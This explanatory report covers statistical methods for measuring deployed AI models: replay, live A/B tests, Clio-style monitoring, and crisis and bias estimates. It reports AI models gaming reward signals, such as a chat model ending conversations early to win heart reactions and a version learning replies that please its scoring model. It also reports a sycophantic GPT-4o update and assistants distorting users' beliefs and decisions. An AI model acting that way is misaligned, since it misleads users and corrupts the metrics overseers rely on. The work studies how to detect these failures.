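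The card compares overall rates of misbehavior, but a developer could also compare ordinary features of the replies pair by pair, such as which of two painkillers each model recommends. If the two models differ on a feature in 20% of pairs, detecting a shift of half a percentage point takes about 62,800 pairs. Williams and colleagues replayed more than 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 alone. That many pairs could reveal a shift of about 0.3 percentage points in a feature that could appear in any conversation.

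Most features that matter arise in only a small share of conversations. If one in 1,000 conversations involved a choice between painkillers, a random sample would need about 63 million conversations to contain 62,800 relevant ones. The developer would have to search its records for the relevant conversations and replay only those.

A comparison between models also cannot reveal a bias that both of them have. To find one, the developer has to run a counterfactual audit on the replayed conversations, with both models answering both versions of each conversation. If each model's two replies differ on the measured outcome in 5% of conversations, detecting a change of half a percentage point in the bias takes about 31,400 conversations, each with four replies.

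Flaws in the setup cancel out only if they affect both models equally. An unrealistic browser tool will distort the results more for a model that searches the web more often, and the grader's error rates may differ between the models. The replayed conversations also contain the old model's replies, which the new model may imitate. This would make a shift look smaller than it will be in conversations the new model has from the start.

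With hundreds of thousands of pairs, a new model will probably show statistically significant differences from the old one on a large share of the features measured. Most of those differences will be harmless, so the developer has to decide beforehand which features matter. OpenAI says replay could predict any property of a model in deployment, but its published checks against real use cover only misbehavior. Nobody yet knows how small a shift paired replay can detect in practice. Replay also stops at the model's next reply, so it cannot show whether a shift in the replies changes what users believe or do.

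## Randomized experiments on live users

To find out how a new model changes what people do, a developer has to give it to some users and compare them with users who still have the old one.

### How an online experiment works

An online controlled experiment, usually called an A/B test, randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a new one. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average except for the version they use. If their behavior then differs by more than chance would explain, the new version caused the difference.

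The developer chooses in advance a primary metric that the change should improve, such as the share of users who come back the next week. The developer also chooses guardrail metrics that must not get worse, such as complaints or unsafe replies. In the recommender systems that *AgentX* (2026) describes, a change that breaches a guardrail goes to a person for review instead of being canceled automatically. Those guardrails combine several measures, so a gain in one may offset a loss in another and hide a small harm.

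Developers usually start with a small group so that a serious fault reaches few people. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a test of a design assistant in which software sorted users into 1,000 buckets by account ID, so each person stayed on the same version throughout. Each version went to 1% of users for the first four days and to 10% after that.

A small test will rarely show a statistically significant worsening even when the new version is worse, so it is safer to set a margin, such as 0.05 percentage points, and release the new version only if the confidence interval rules out a larger worsening.

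### How many users a test needs

The usual rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is

n ≈ 16 × variance / difference²

This is the earlier formula for two separate groups, with equal variances and 2 × 7.85 rounded up to 16.

Suppose 5% of users report a problem with an answer in a given week. The variance, p(1 − p), is then 0.0475. A 1% relative change would move the rate from 5.00% to 5.05%, a difference of 0.0005. Detecting it takes 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0005², or about 3 million users per group. Detecting a 10% relative change takes only about 30,000 per group.

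The first stage of a rollout is therefore a weak test for most products. If a product has a million users, a 1% group contains 10,000 people, and the minimum detectable effect on a 5% rate is about 0.9 percentage points. A test of that size can catch a broken update but not a small bias. For ChatGPT, with 1.2 billion weekly users, a 1% group contains 12 million people, which is enough to detect a change of about 0.025 points.

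Developers can reduce the number of users they need by taking account of what those users did before the test. Some people always write more messages or file more complaints than others, and by chance one group may start with more of them. CUPED (Controlled Experiments Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data) subtracts the part of the final difference that this head start predicts:

adjusted difference = (Y₁ − Y₀) − θ × (X₁ − X₀)

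Y₁ and Y₀ are the average outcomes with the new and old versions, and X₁ and X₀ are the same groups' averages on some measure from before the test. If the new group already sent 0.2 more messages a day and θ is 0.8, the analyst subtracts 0.16 from the measured difference. Because chance is equally likely to favor either group, the correction is zero on average and introduces no bias. The best value of θ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, as *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives. The variance then shrinks to

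adjusted variance = original variance × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. With a correlation of 0.7, the variance falls by 49%, and the test above needs about 1.6 million users per group instead of 3 million.

*From Augmentation to Decomposition* (Deng, Hagar and colleagues, 2023) reports that major experimentation platforms have adopted the method since its introduction in 2013. It helps most with outcomes that past behavior predicts well, such as how often someone uses a product. It does little for new users, who have no history, or for a rare harm that past behavior hardly predicts.

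### A voting message to 61 million people

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook tested whether a message could get people to vote (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). About 60 million adult users saw a reminder at the top of their feed with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,044 users saw the same reminder without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no reminder.

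The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the pictures than among people who saw no message (standard error 0.17 points, p = 0.02). The reminder without pictures had no measurable effect.

The pictures raised clicks on "I Voted" by 2.08 percentage points compared with the plain reminder, but raised actual voting by only 0.39 points. A developer who measured only clicks would have overestimated the effect on voting about fivefold.

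Despite its size, the experiment was barely large enough. If the researchers matched every group to voting records at the same rate, the control group had only about 63,000 matched people, and nearly all the uncertainty came from that group. The minimum detectable effect was about 0.48 points, more than the effect the study found. Splitting the same 6.3 million people evenly would have cut the standard error to about a fifth of its size. A significant result from a test with this little power probably overstates the effect somewhat, but *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a replication in the 2012 presidential election that again found a significant increase in voting.

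Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 among close friends of the people who saw it. The second number depends on a more complicated analysis, which compared people whose friends had been assigned to different groups and checked the result against simulations that reshuffled the assignments.

### The emotional-contagion study and consent

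In January 2012, Facebook ran a one-week experiment on 689,003 people to see whether friends' emotions affect what users write. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that the software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the feed, depending on the user. For two control groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups wrote at least one post that week.

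People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves. The share fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, while the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When the software hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The evidence for this rise in positive words is weaker than the paper suggests, because the paper gives a p-value below 0.3% but its test statistic of 2.19 corresponds to about 3%.

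The paper concludes that friends' posts influence moods, but the experiment measured only words, and someone may write less cheerfully without feeling worse. The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote, an outcome unrelated to contagion. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words in total.

The study's publication caused an outcry. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, identifies two main objections, that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Kramer and colleagues had argued that accepting the terms was informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the three worked at the time of the study, had decided that its review program did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

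The journal did not retract the paper. Verma, its editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules for research on people. But he called it a matter of concern that the company may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. According to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, participants in the voting experiment had not known about it either.

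### Tests of language models on live users

A Meta study reports unusually complete numbers compared with other live tests of language models published in 2025 and 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how strongly training rewarded replies likely to get a heart emoji, or "love reaction", from users. The baseline ignored this signal, the moderate version gave it a small weight, and the aggressive version gave it three times that weight. The team then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the versions and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts per version.

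| Version | Love reactions per million prompts | Change from baseline | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 1,097 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 1,280 | +28% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version scored best on the primary metric. But it had learned that people often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and it had begun to end conversations before users were finished. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In tests before the release, helpfulness scores assigned by another model had fallen by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one.

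The rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% is small, and many conversations end with a goodbye, so someone who read a single reply from the moderate version would rarely suspect anything. The increase is clear across a million replies per version, but only if someone thinks to count that word. Tracking love reactions alone would not have revealed it.

The evidence for the 9.7% increase is fragile. Its 95% interval runs from 7 to 187 extra reactions per million prompts, and the minimum detectable effect was about 126. Han and colleagues also calculated their intervals as if every prompt were independent, although they randomized users, who may each send many prompts. A design effect of only 1.2 would make the 9.7% increase nonsignificant, while the 28% increase would remain significant with a design effect of up to almost nine.

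Meta also tests its models for social chat this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven-day tests of eight successive versions, typically with 10% of traffic on each side. Seven versions increased engagement, but V12 reduced engagement depth by 2.9%, even though the scoring model used in training had rated V12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user prompts. The live test therefore showed that V12 had learned to write replies that scored well instead of replies that users liked.

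The measure of depth can also mislead because it averages engagement only over people who used the product during the week. If a new version drives away casual users, the average rises because the heavy users remain, even though nobody has become more engaged.

Other live tests have contradicted what developers expected. *DIAL* (2025) describes chatbots that caused more problems for users in a live test after developers had retrained them to cause fewer. Google assigned 29,000 of its software engineers and other users to either its standard Gemini model or a version adapted to the company's code, without telling them which. According to *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026), users of the adapted version submitted 11% to 14% more code changes made with the agent. Some users noticed that they had the weaker model and looked for ways to avoid it. When people can avoid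 a version they dislike, the comparison understates the difference between the versions.

Experiments on products with fewer users can detect only large effects. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared versions of a coding agent over two to three weeks, with at least 150 user ratings per version on a five-point scale. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the minimum detectable effect is about a third of a point.

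### What these experiments miss

An experiment detects only changes in the outcomes that someone measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* acknowledges that live tests of a GPT-4o update looked favorable, although the update turned out to be excessively agreeable. This problem is worse when a model harms people who don't use it. If an employer tests two screening models and measures only how satisfied its recruiters are, the data won't show harm to applicants.

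The employer could measure the bias directly by randomly assigning each application to one of two models, then comparing the models' gaps in pass rates between two groups of equally qualified applicants. This takes many applications because the estimate combines the noise of four pass rates, one for each group under each model. Detecting a half-point change in the gap takes about 314,000 applications per group for each model, or nearly 1.3 million in total.

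Like paired replay, even a test of that size cannot detect a bias that both models share. Detecting a shared bias requires a control group that gets no model output. *The Washington Post* used such a control in late 2024, before it launched AI answers in its site search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes 37,561 readers, of whom 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results and 26,639 saw only the results. It concludes that the answers diversified readers' collective attention and also increased the news they had in common. The share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly but significantly before their first search. Adjusting for those differences barely changed the results.

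Live results can also mislead because users adapt their requests to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which two models draft emails for 100 users each. Both write a usable first draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages users to make harder requests. In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult ones. Although the new model does at least as well on both types of request, its success rate over the two rounds is 81.1%, compared with 86.7% for the old one.

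A developer who looked only at the overall rate would keep the worse model. A harmful model could likewise look safe if it steered people toward easy requests. Li recommends reporting which tasks users attempted and how well each model did on them. Developers can separately measure how the models differ on identical prompts, for example by replay.

Most live tests last a week or a few weeks, so they miss effects that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on an assistant. Some early effects also fade once the novelty wears off. Li notes that people who have learned not to ask the old model about a topic may be slow to try it with the new one. At first, they would notice neither an improvement on that topic nor a new fault. Developers often try to predict long-term outcomes from early ones, but *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) warns that this is difficult even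 with data from real people.

Users also influence one another, which statisticians call interference. In the voting experiment, about 98% of users saw the message with pictures, so almost everyone in the control group had friends who had seen it. Friends' influence raised turnout in both groups, so comparing the groups could not measure it. Bond and colleagues estimated that the direct comparison accounts for only 60,000 of the 340,000 additional votes.

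Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If an assistant improves the cover letters of half the applicants for a set of jobs, some of them will get jobs that would otherwise have gone to applicants in the other half. The test would show a large benefit even if the number of people hired stayed the same.

One remedy is to assign whole groups of people who interact, such as companies, to the same version. This requires more users because people in the same company resemble each other. With 100 employees per company and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 6, so the test needs about six times as many people as it would if they were assigned individually. Another precaution is to recommend no version when the evidence is too weak. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) simulates a method that can abstain instead of recommending a version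 that might violate a guardrail.

### Twitter's holdback group

To detect slow effects, a company can run a long experiment in which a randomly chosen holdback group of users stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one.

Twitter created a control group in June 2016, when it began using machine learning to select and order posts on users' home timelines. One percent of accounts kept the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. A random 4% with the new timeline served as the comparison group. New accounts also entered the experiment at random, so the groups included people who joined later. By 2020, nearly 2 million people in the control group used Twitter daily.

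Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, published in PNAS in 2022, used these groups to check for political bias. They collected posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020 and calculated how much further the posts reached on the new timeline:

amplification = (share of comparison group reached / share of control group reached) − 1

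An amplification of 100% means the new timeline doubled a party's reach. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party had significantly higher amplification than the main left-wing party. The difference in Germany was not significant. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

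The result depends on how one counts the audience. When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification separately for each politician, they found no significant link with party. Both findings can be correct, because politicians from one party may reach many of the same people, and a party's total audience counts each person once. The experiment also does not explain the gap, which may have arisen because parties use Twitter differently and the ranking system responds to those differences.

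Interference probably made the measured effects too small, because people with the old timeline still saw posts that others had found through the new one and shared. Users in the comparison group could also temporarily switch to the chronological order. Twitter kept changing the ranking system, partly in response to this experiment, so the results reflect a changing product instead of one fixed algorithm.

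Despite these problems, researchers were able to use the holdback group, which Twitter had set up to monitor timeline quality, to investigate a question four years after the experiment began. A short test that ended in 2016 would have left no control group for comparison in 2020. Because the control group had no personalized ranking on its home timeline, the comparison could also reveal a bias present in every version of the ranking system.

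A language model developer that keeps 1% of users on last year's model would learn about slow effects of the update, but not about biases that both models share. Finding those would require a comparison group with no assistant, which is feasible for an AI feature inside another product but hardly for a chatbot. Keeping an old model running also costs money, and its users miss any safety improvements in the new one.

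### Looking at the results early

Developers watch live tests as the data come in, partly to stop a harmful one quickly. But stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate, as it does in bias screens that run in stages. If developers keep checking indefinitely, a false alarm becomes practically certain.

An always-valid sequential test keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% no matter how often the developer checks the results. The e-values described earlier are one way to build such a test. Another is a confidence interval wide enough that, with 95% probability, it contains the true effect throughout the test. In one common version, the interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 in an ordinary test. Detecting the same effect can therefore take almost twice as many users. But if the harm is larger than expected,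 the developer can stop well before the planned end.

This protects against false alarms but does not correct for novelty or interference. Stopping early also makes the test less likely to detect slow effects. A developer can stop quickly for harm while still requiring a full-length test before releasing a version that looks good. Accepting more false alarms may also make sense for a guardrail, since a mistaken pause usually does less damage than continued harm.

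### Exposing people to the suspected harm

A live test can detect a harm only if some people suffer it, but it puts fewer people at risk than releasing the new version to everyone. Suppose an update would raise the share of users who have a harmful outcome in a given week from 5.00% to 5.05%. Testing the update on 3 million users for that week would harm about 1,500 more people than the old version would have, while releasing it to 1.2 billion would harm 600,000 more.

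That calculation does not settle the question of consent. The 1,500 people did not volunteer, and the benefit goes mostly to others. The company may also have no good reason to release the version. The emotional-contagion study provoked anger partly because the researchers deliberately hid posts to see how people would react. But a company that changes a product for everyone without a test also acts without consent, and it learns less about the result.

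Whether to run an experiment also depends on how severe the harm is. Detecting an increase in dangerous medical answers from 1 to 1.2 in 100,000 would take about 43 million conversations with the new model and produce about 86 additional failures. If each failure could kill someone, a developer who already suspects the increase should look for the fault by replaying old conversations, where nobody acts on the answers, instead of testing on live users.

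Tests without users can also eliminate many bad versions when the harm is milder. Han and colleagues used a fixed set of 10,000 prompts to predict how love reactions would change, and across ten earlier models their predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in live tests. But they caution that slow outcomes, such as whether people keep using the product, are much harder to predict. Measuring those outcomes still requires observing real users.

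A developer can ask for volunteers, which answers much of the objection about consent. Random assignment among volunteers gives a fair comparison, though the result may not apply to people who declined. If the developer instead enrolls users automatically, the test is easier to justify if they can leave it and someone outside the company has reviewed the risks. The test also needs enough users to justify exposing them to the harm. With only ten thousand, it would have almost no chance of detecting the increase from 5.00% to 5.05%.

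## Monitoring a deployed model across its users

After releasing a model, a developer can keep measuring its behavior by grading a sample of users' conversations with it. The sample contains the prompts users actually send, and it can be larger than most tests. But unless the developer has kept a holdback group, everyone has the same model, so there is no comparison group.

### Measuring conversations that nobody reads

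In the simplest form of monitoring, the developer draws a random sample of replies, has a grader label each one, and reports the share that show a given behavior. The difficulty is privacy, because people tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and employers, and few expect the company's staff to read those conversations.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built Clio, an early answer to this problem, at Anthropic. A language model extracts information from each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. Software converts this information into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and groups them into clusters. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes summaries that still contain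 private information. Analysts see the summaries and the size of each cluster, but no conversations.

Clustering can reveal patterns that are invisible in any single conversation. With Clio, Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is enough to discover what people are doing, but if 6% of conversations are miscategorized, a half-point difference between two clusters means little. Once a developer knows which behavior to look for, a grader built for that behavior measures it better.

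Anthropic has since renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights, and several other companies have built similar systems. These systems mostly protect users' privacy with layers of precautions, without a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained synthetic medical chats. It found that the layers together did not reliably protect a targeted user from an attacker who could add conversations to the data. The paper argues that such systems need formal guarantees, which a system called Urania already offers.

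Formal privacy guarantees usually rely on differential privacy, which requires a method's published results to be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. For a simple count, this reduces precision only slightly. If each person contributes at most one reply, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 satisfies a common version of the guarantee, while a daily count of 50 bad replies already varies by about 7 through chance. Written summaries are harder to protect this way, so Tamkin and colleagues relied on layers of privacy protection.

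### Conversations that weaken people's judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study what they call disempowerment. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, and looked for three types of risk. In reality distortion, the assistant may lead the user to false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, the user delegates moral judgments to the assistant. In action distortion, the user lets the assistant make or script personal decisions.

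A small model first removed conversations where none of this could matter, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each type. For reality distortion, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

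| Type | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

With 1.5 million conversations, chance hardly affects these numbers. The 95% interval for severe reality distortion is about 0.072% to 0.080%. Grader error adds much more uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. Suppose the true rate of moderate reality distortion is 1 in 245 and the grader rates a tenth of those cases as severe. These errors alone would account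 for more than half of the reported severe rate. The screening step caused errors in the other direction by dropping about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

Such errors cannot easily explain the large differences between topics. In the paper, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment (the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%). In software development, which accounts for about 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. An overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who asks for advice about a partner. It could also stay flat while the model got worse at giving such advice, if coding's share of conversations grew at the same time.

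The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Like the love reactions in Meta's experiment, these ratings would steer a developer toward the worse model. Ratings were below average when a conversation showed signs that the user had acted against their own values or judgment, often with regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favorably, so they are unlikely to complain.

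### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of users who show possible signs of a mental-health emergency or unhealthy attachment. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The last column shows the numbers for the 1.2 billion users of September 2026, assuming the same shares.

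| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign. For suicide, the message figure is defined more broadly than the user figure, since it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

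The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one message in a week is enough to count a person. If people with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such a sign. A developer can make the same behavior look several times rarer by reporting the share of messages instead of the share of users. Messages are the natural unit for a harm that one bad reply can cause, but counting people makes more sense for a harm that builds up over many conversations, such as dependence.

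These figures describe the condition of the users, many of whom would have been in crisis even if they had never used ChatGPT. Estimating how many people the model fails also requires the share of replies in these conversations that are bad. OpenAI reports that an update reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real use, but it does not give the rates themselves. At the mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion prompts a day, 0.05% is 1.25 million messages a day. A 65% reduction could be from 10% to 3.5% of replies, leaving about 44,000 failures a day, or from 1% to 0.35%, leaving about 4,400.

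In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to provoke failures, so the remaining 9% doesn't show how often replies would be unacceptable in ordinary use. The standard is also somewhat uncertain, since clinicians judging whether replies were acceptable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

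OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new user count but no new crisis rates. The company's first report on teenage users followed in October. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters, gives the report's main figures: teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. The 2025 estimates therefore remain the best public figures on signs of crisis. Later estimates may be hard to compare with them, since OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

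### A shift that no single answer shows

Monitoring usually means grading replies one at a time. This works for rare failures, such as a reply that encourages self-harm, but it can miss a small shift across many replies.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a stress test of about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. The models' answers were least neutral when the prompts were liberal and emotionally charged.

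OpenAI then graded a sample of real ChatGPT replies in the same way and estimated that less than 0.01% show any sign of political bias. At 2.5 billion replies a day, that could still be up to 250,000 biased replies daily. The percentage is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of replies are political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political replies are biased.

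The larger problem is that a model can lean to one side even when no single reply is biased. Suppose a million people ask ChatGPT to name one economist to read on tax policy, and it names someone on the left 55% of the time and someone on the right 45% of the time. One name is a fair answer to the question, so the grader has no reason to mark any of the replies as biased, but economists on the left still get 100,000 more recommendations. OpenAI's stress test can reveal some differences of this kind because it compares answers to opposite wordings, but its estimate of bias in real use comes from grading each reply separately.

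To find the lean, someone has to count the names across all the replies and compare the counts with a standard. Kobak and colleagues did this kind of comparison in a 2025 study of excess vocabulary in biomedical abstracts. For all the abstracts published in a year, they compared each word's frequency with the frequency predicted from earlier trends. This meant they didn't have to decide whether a language model had written any particular abstract, which is hard to do reliably. Words such as "delves" had suddenly become far more common. If earlier trends predict that a word will appear in 1% of abstracts and it appears in 4%, something new accounts for at least 3% of abstracts. From many such words, they estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

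A developer could do the same with a model's replies, counting words, brands or recommended treatments each month and comparing the counts with those of the previous model. The developer wouldn't need to suspect a particular word beforehand, but would need to correct for false alarms across thousands of comparisons. Kobak and colleagues could use abstracts from before ChatGPT as a baseline, but a developer has no such baseline for a bias that every version of its model has shared. Someone would then have to decide what split is neutral, and for economists it may not be 50/50.

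### Detecting a change over time

Suppose 0.05% of a model's replies have some fault, and the developer grades 100,000 random replies a day. The grader will flag 50 a day on average. The standard deviation of a count of rare, independent events is about the square root of its average, or about 7 here, so the daily count will usually be between 36 and 64.

An update then raises the fault rate by a fifth, to 0.06%. At 2.5 billion replies a day, that adds 250,000 faulty replies daily. In the sample, the average daily count rises from 50 to 60, which is well within the usual range. An alarm set at 64 would go off on only about a third of days after the update. It would also go off about once a month if nothing had changed.

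After 30 days, the difference is obvious. The developer would expect about 1,500 flagged replies at the old rate but gets about 1,800. The standard deviation of the monthly total is about 39, so the excess is 7.7 standard deviations. Estimating the old rate from the month before the update adds noise, but the difference is still 5.2 standard errors.

The developer can react sooner with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from factory quality control that adds up small daily excesses:

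today's total = max(0, yesterday's total + today's count − 55)

The number 55 is halfway between the old average and the new one. At the old rate, the total tends to fall by five a day and stays near zero. At the new rate, it rises by about five a day. An alarm that goes off when the total exceeds 25 would detect the change after about six days on average, and false alarms would be more than a year apart. During those six days, users would receive about 1.5 million extra faulty replies.

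A larger sample shortens the delay. With a million graded replies a day, the average daily count would rise from 500 to 600, or 4.5 standard deviations, and the change would be clear on the first day. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at $48.81. At that rate, grading a million replies would cost about $500 a day, a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

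Usage is less steady than these calculations assume. People ask about different things on weekends, during exams and after major news, and misbehavior rates drifted considerably during the deployments that Williams and colleagues studied. A larger sample doesn't help distinguish a worse model from a change in what users ask. A new version of the grader can also make the model's behavior appear to change, so the developer should run both versions on the same old conversations before switching.

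These swings are a greater obstacle to finding small shifts in common decisions. Detecting a drop in the screening model's pass rate from 50.0% to 49.5% takes about 157,000 applications before the change and as many after it, which a busy service might process in days. But the average quality of applicants could easily change enough in that time to move the pass rate by half a point, so the developer could detect a real drop without knowing whether the model contributed to it.

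### Cause, comparison and consequences

In the disempowerment study's rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons that remain unknown. It rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics cannot fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models, because the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

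The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose that 5 of 100 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 40 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model halves the mistakes, 80 rated conversations remain and the same 5 make up 6.25% of them. The rate has risen by a quarter, although the model treats people as before. To check whether that treatment has changed, Anthropic could have the old and new models reply to the same conversations, as in replay before release.

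Without a comparison group, monitoring also cannot show what would have happened without an intervention. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's report on teenagers says that in nearly half of the conversations with a reminder to take a break, the user paused or left within five minutes. The company presents this as a sign that its measures work, but teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and many would have stopped within five minutes anyway. Randomly withholding the reminder from some teenagers would show how much difference it makes.

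Many consequences occur outside the conversation. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that they had taken actions they may not have wanted. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably a lower bound, partly because people who regret a message may not return to tell the assistant. They also analyzed each conversation separately, which protects privacy but prevented them from following a person over time and seeing harm that accumulates slowly. When a recruiter uses an assistant to rank applicants, the people it may harm appear in the conversation only as the subjects of a file.

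### Who can examine the data

Developers hold nearly all usage data and decide what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues note that companies have a competitive reason to withhold this data even when publishing it would serve the public, since rivals could learn about a company's customers from it.

Anthropic (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which outside researchers chose the questions. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each used Anthropic Insights to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only aggregate results. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might enable misuse, but it had no say over the conclusions.

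Because nobody can read the conversations under this arrangement, it is hard to notice when a badly worded question puts them into misleading categories. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but some that worked there failed on Claude's traffic. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason. The appendix also warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find a fault, however minor, in every one. Researchers who want to measure harm should therefore allow the answer "nothing notable".

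A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations in the data. Anthropic considered that attack but judged it too difficult to be worthwhile. It plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will improve privacy but hide behaviors that affect few people.

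A sample of 250,000 is also too small to detect modest changes in rare behavior. If a fault rose from 0.05% to 0.06% of conversations, a sample from before the change would contain about 125 cases and one from after it about 150. That difference is only 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

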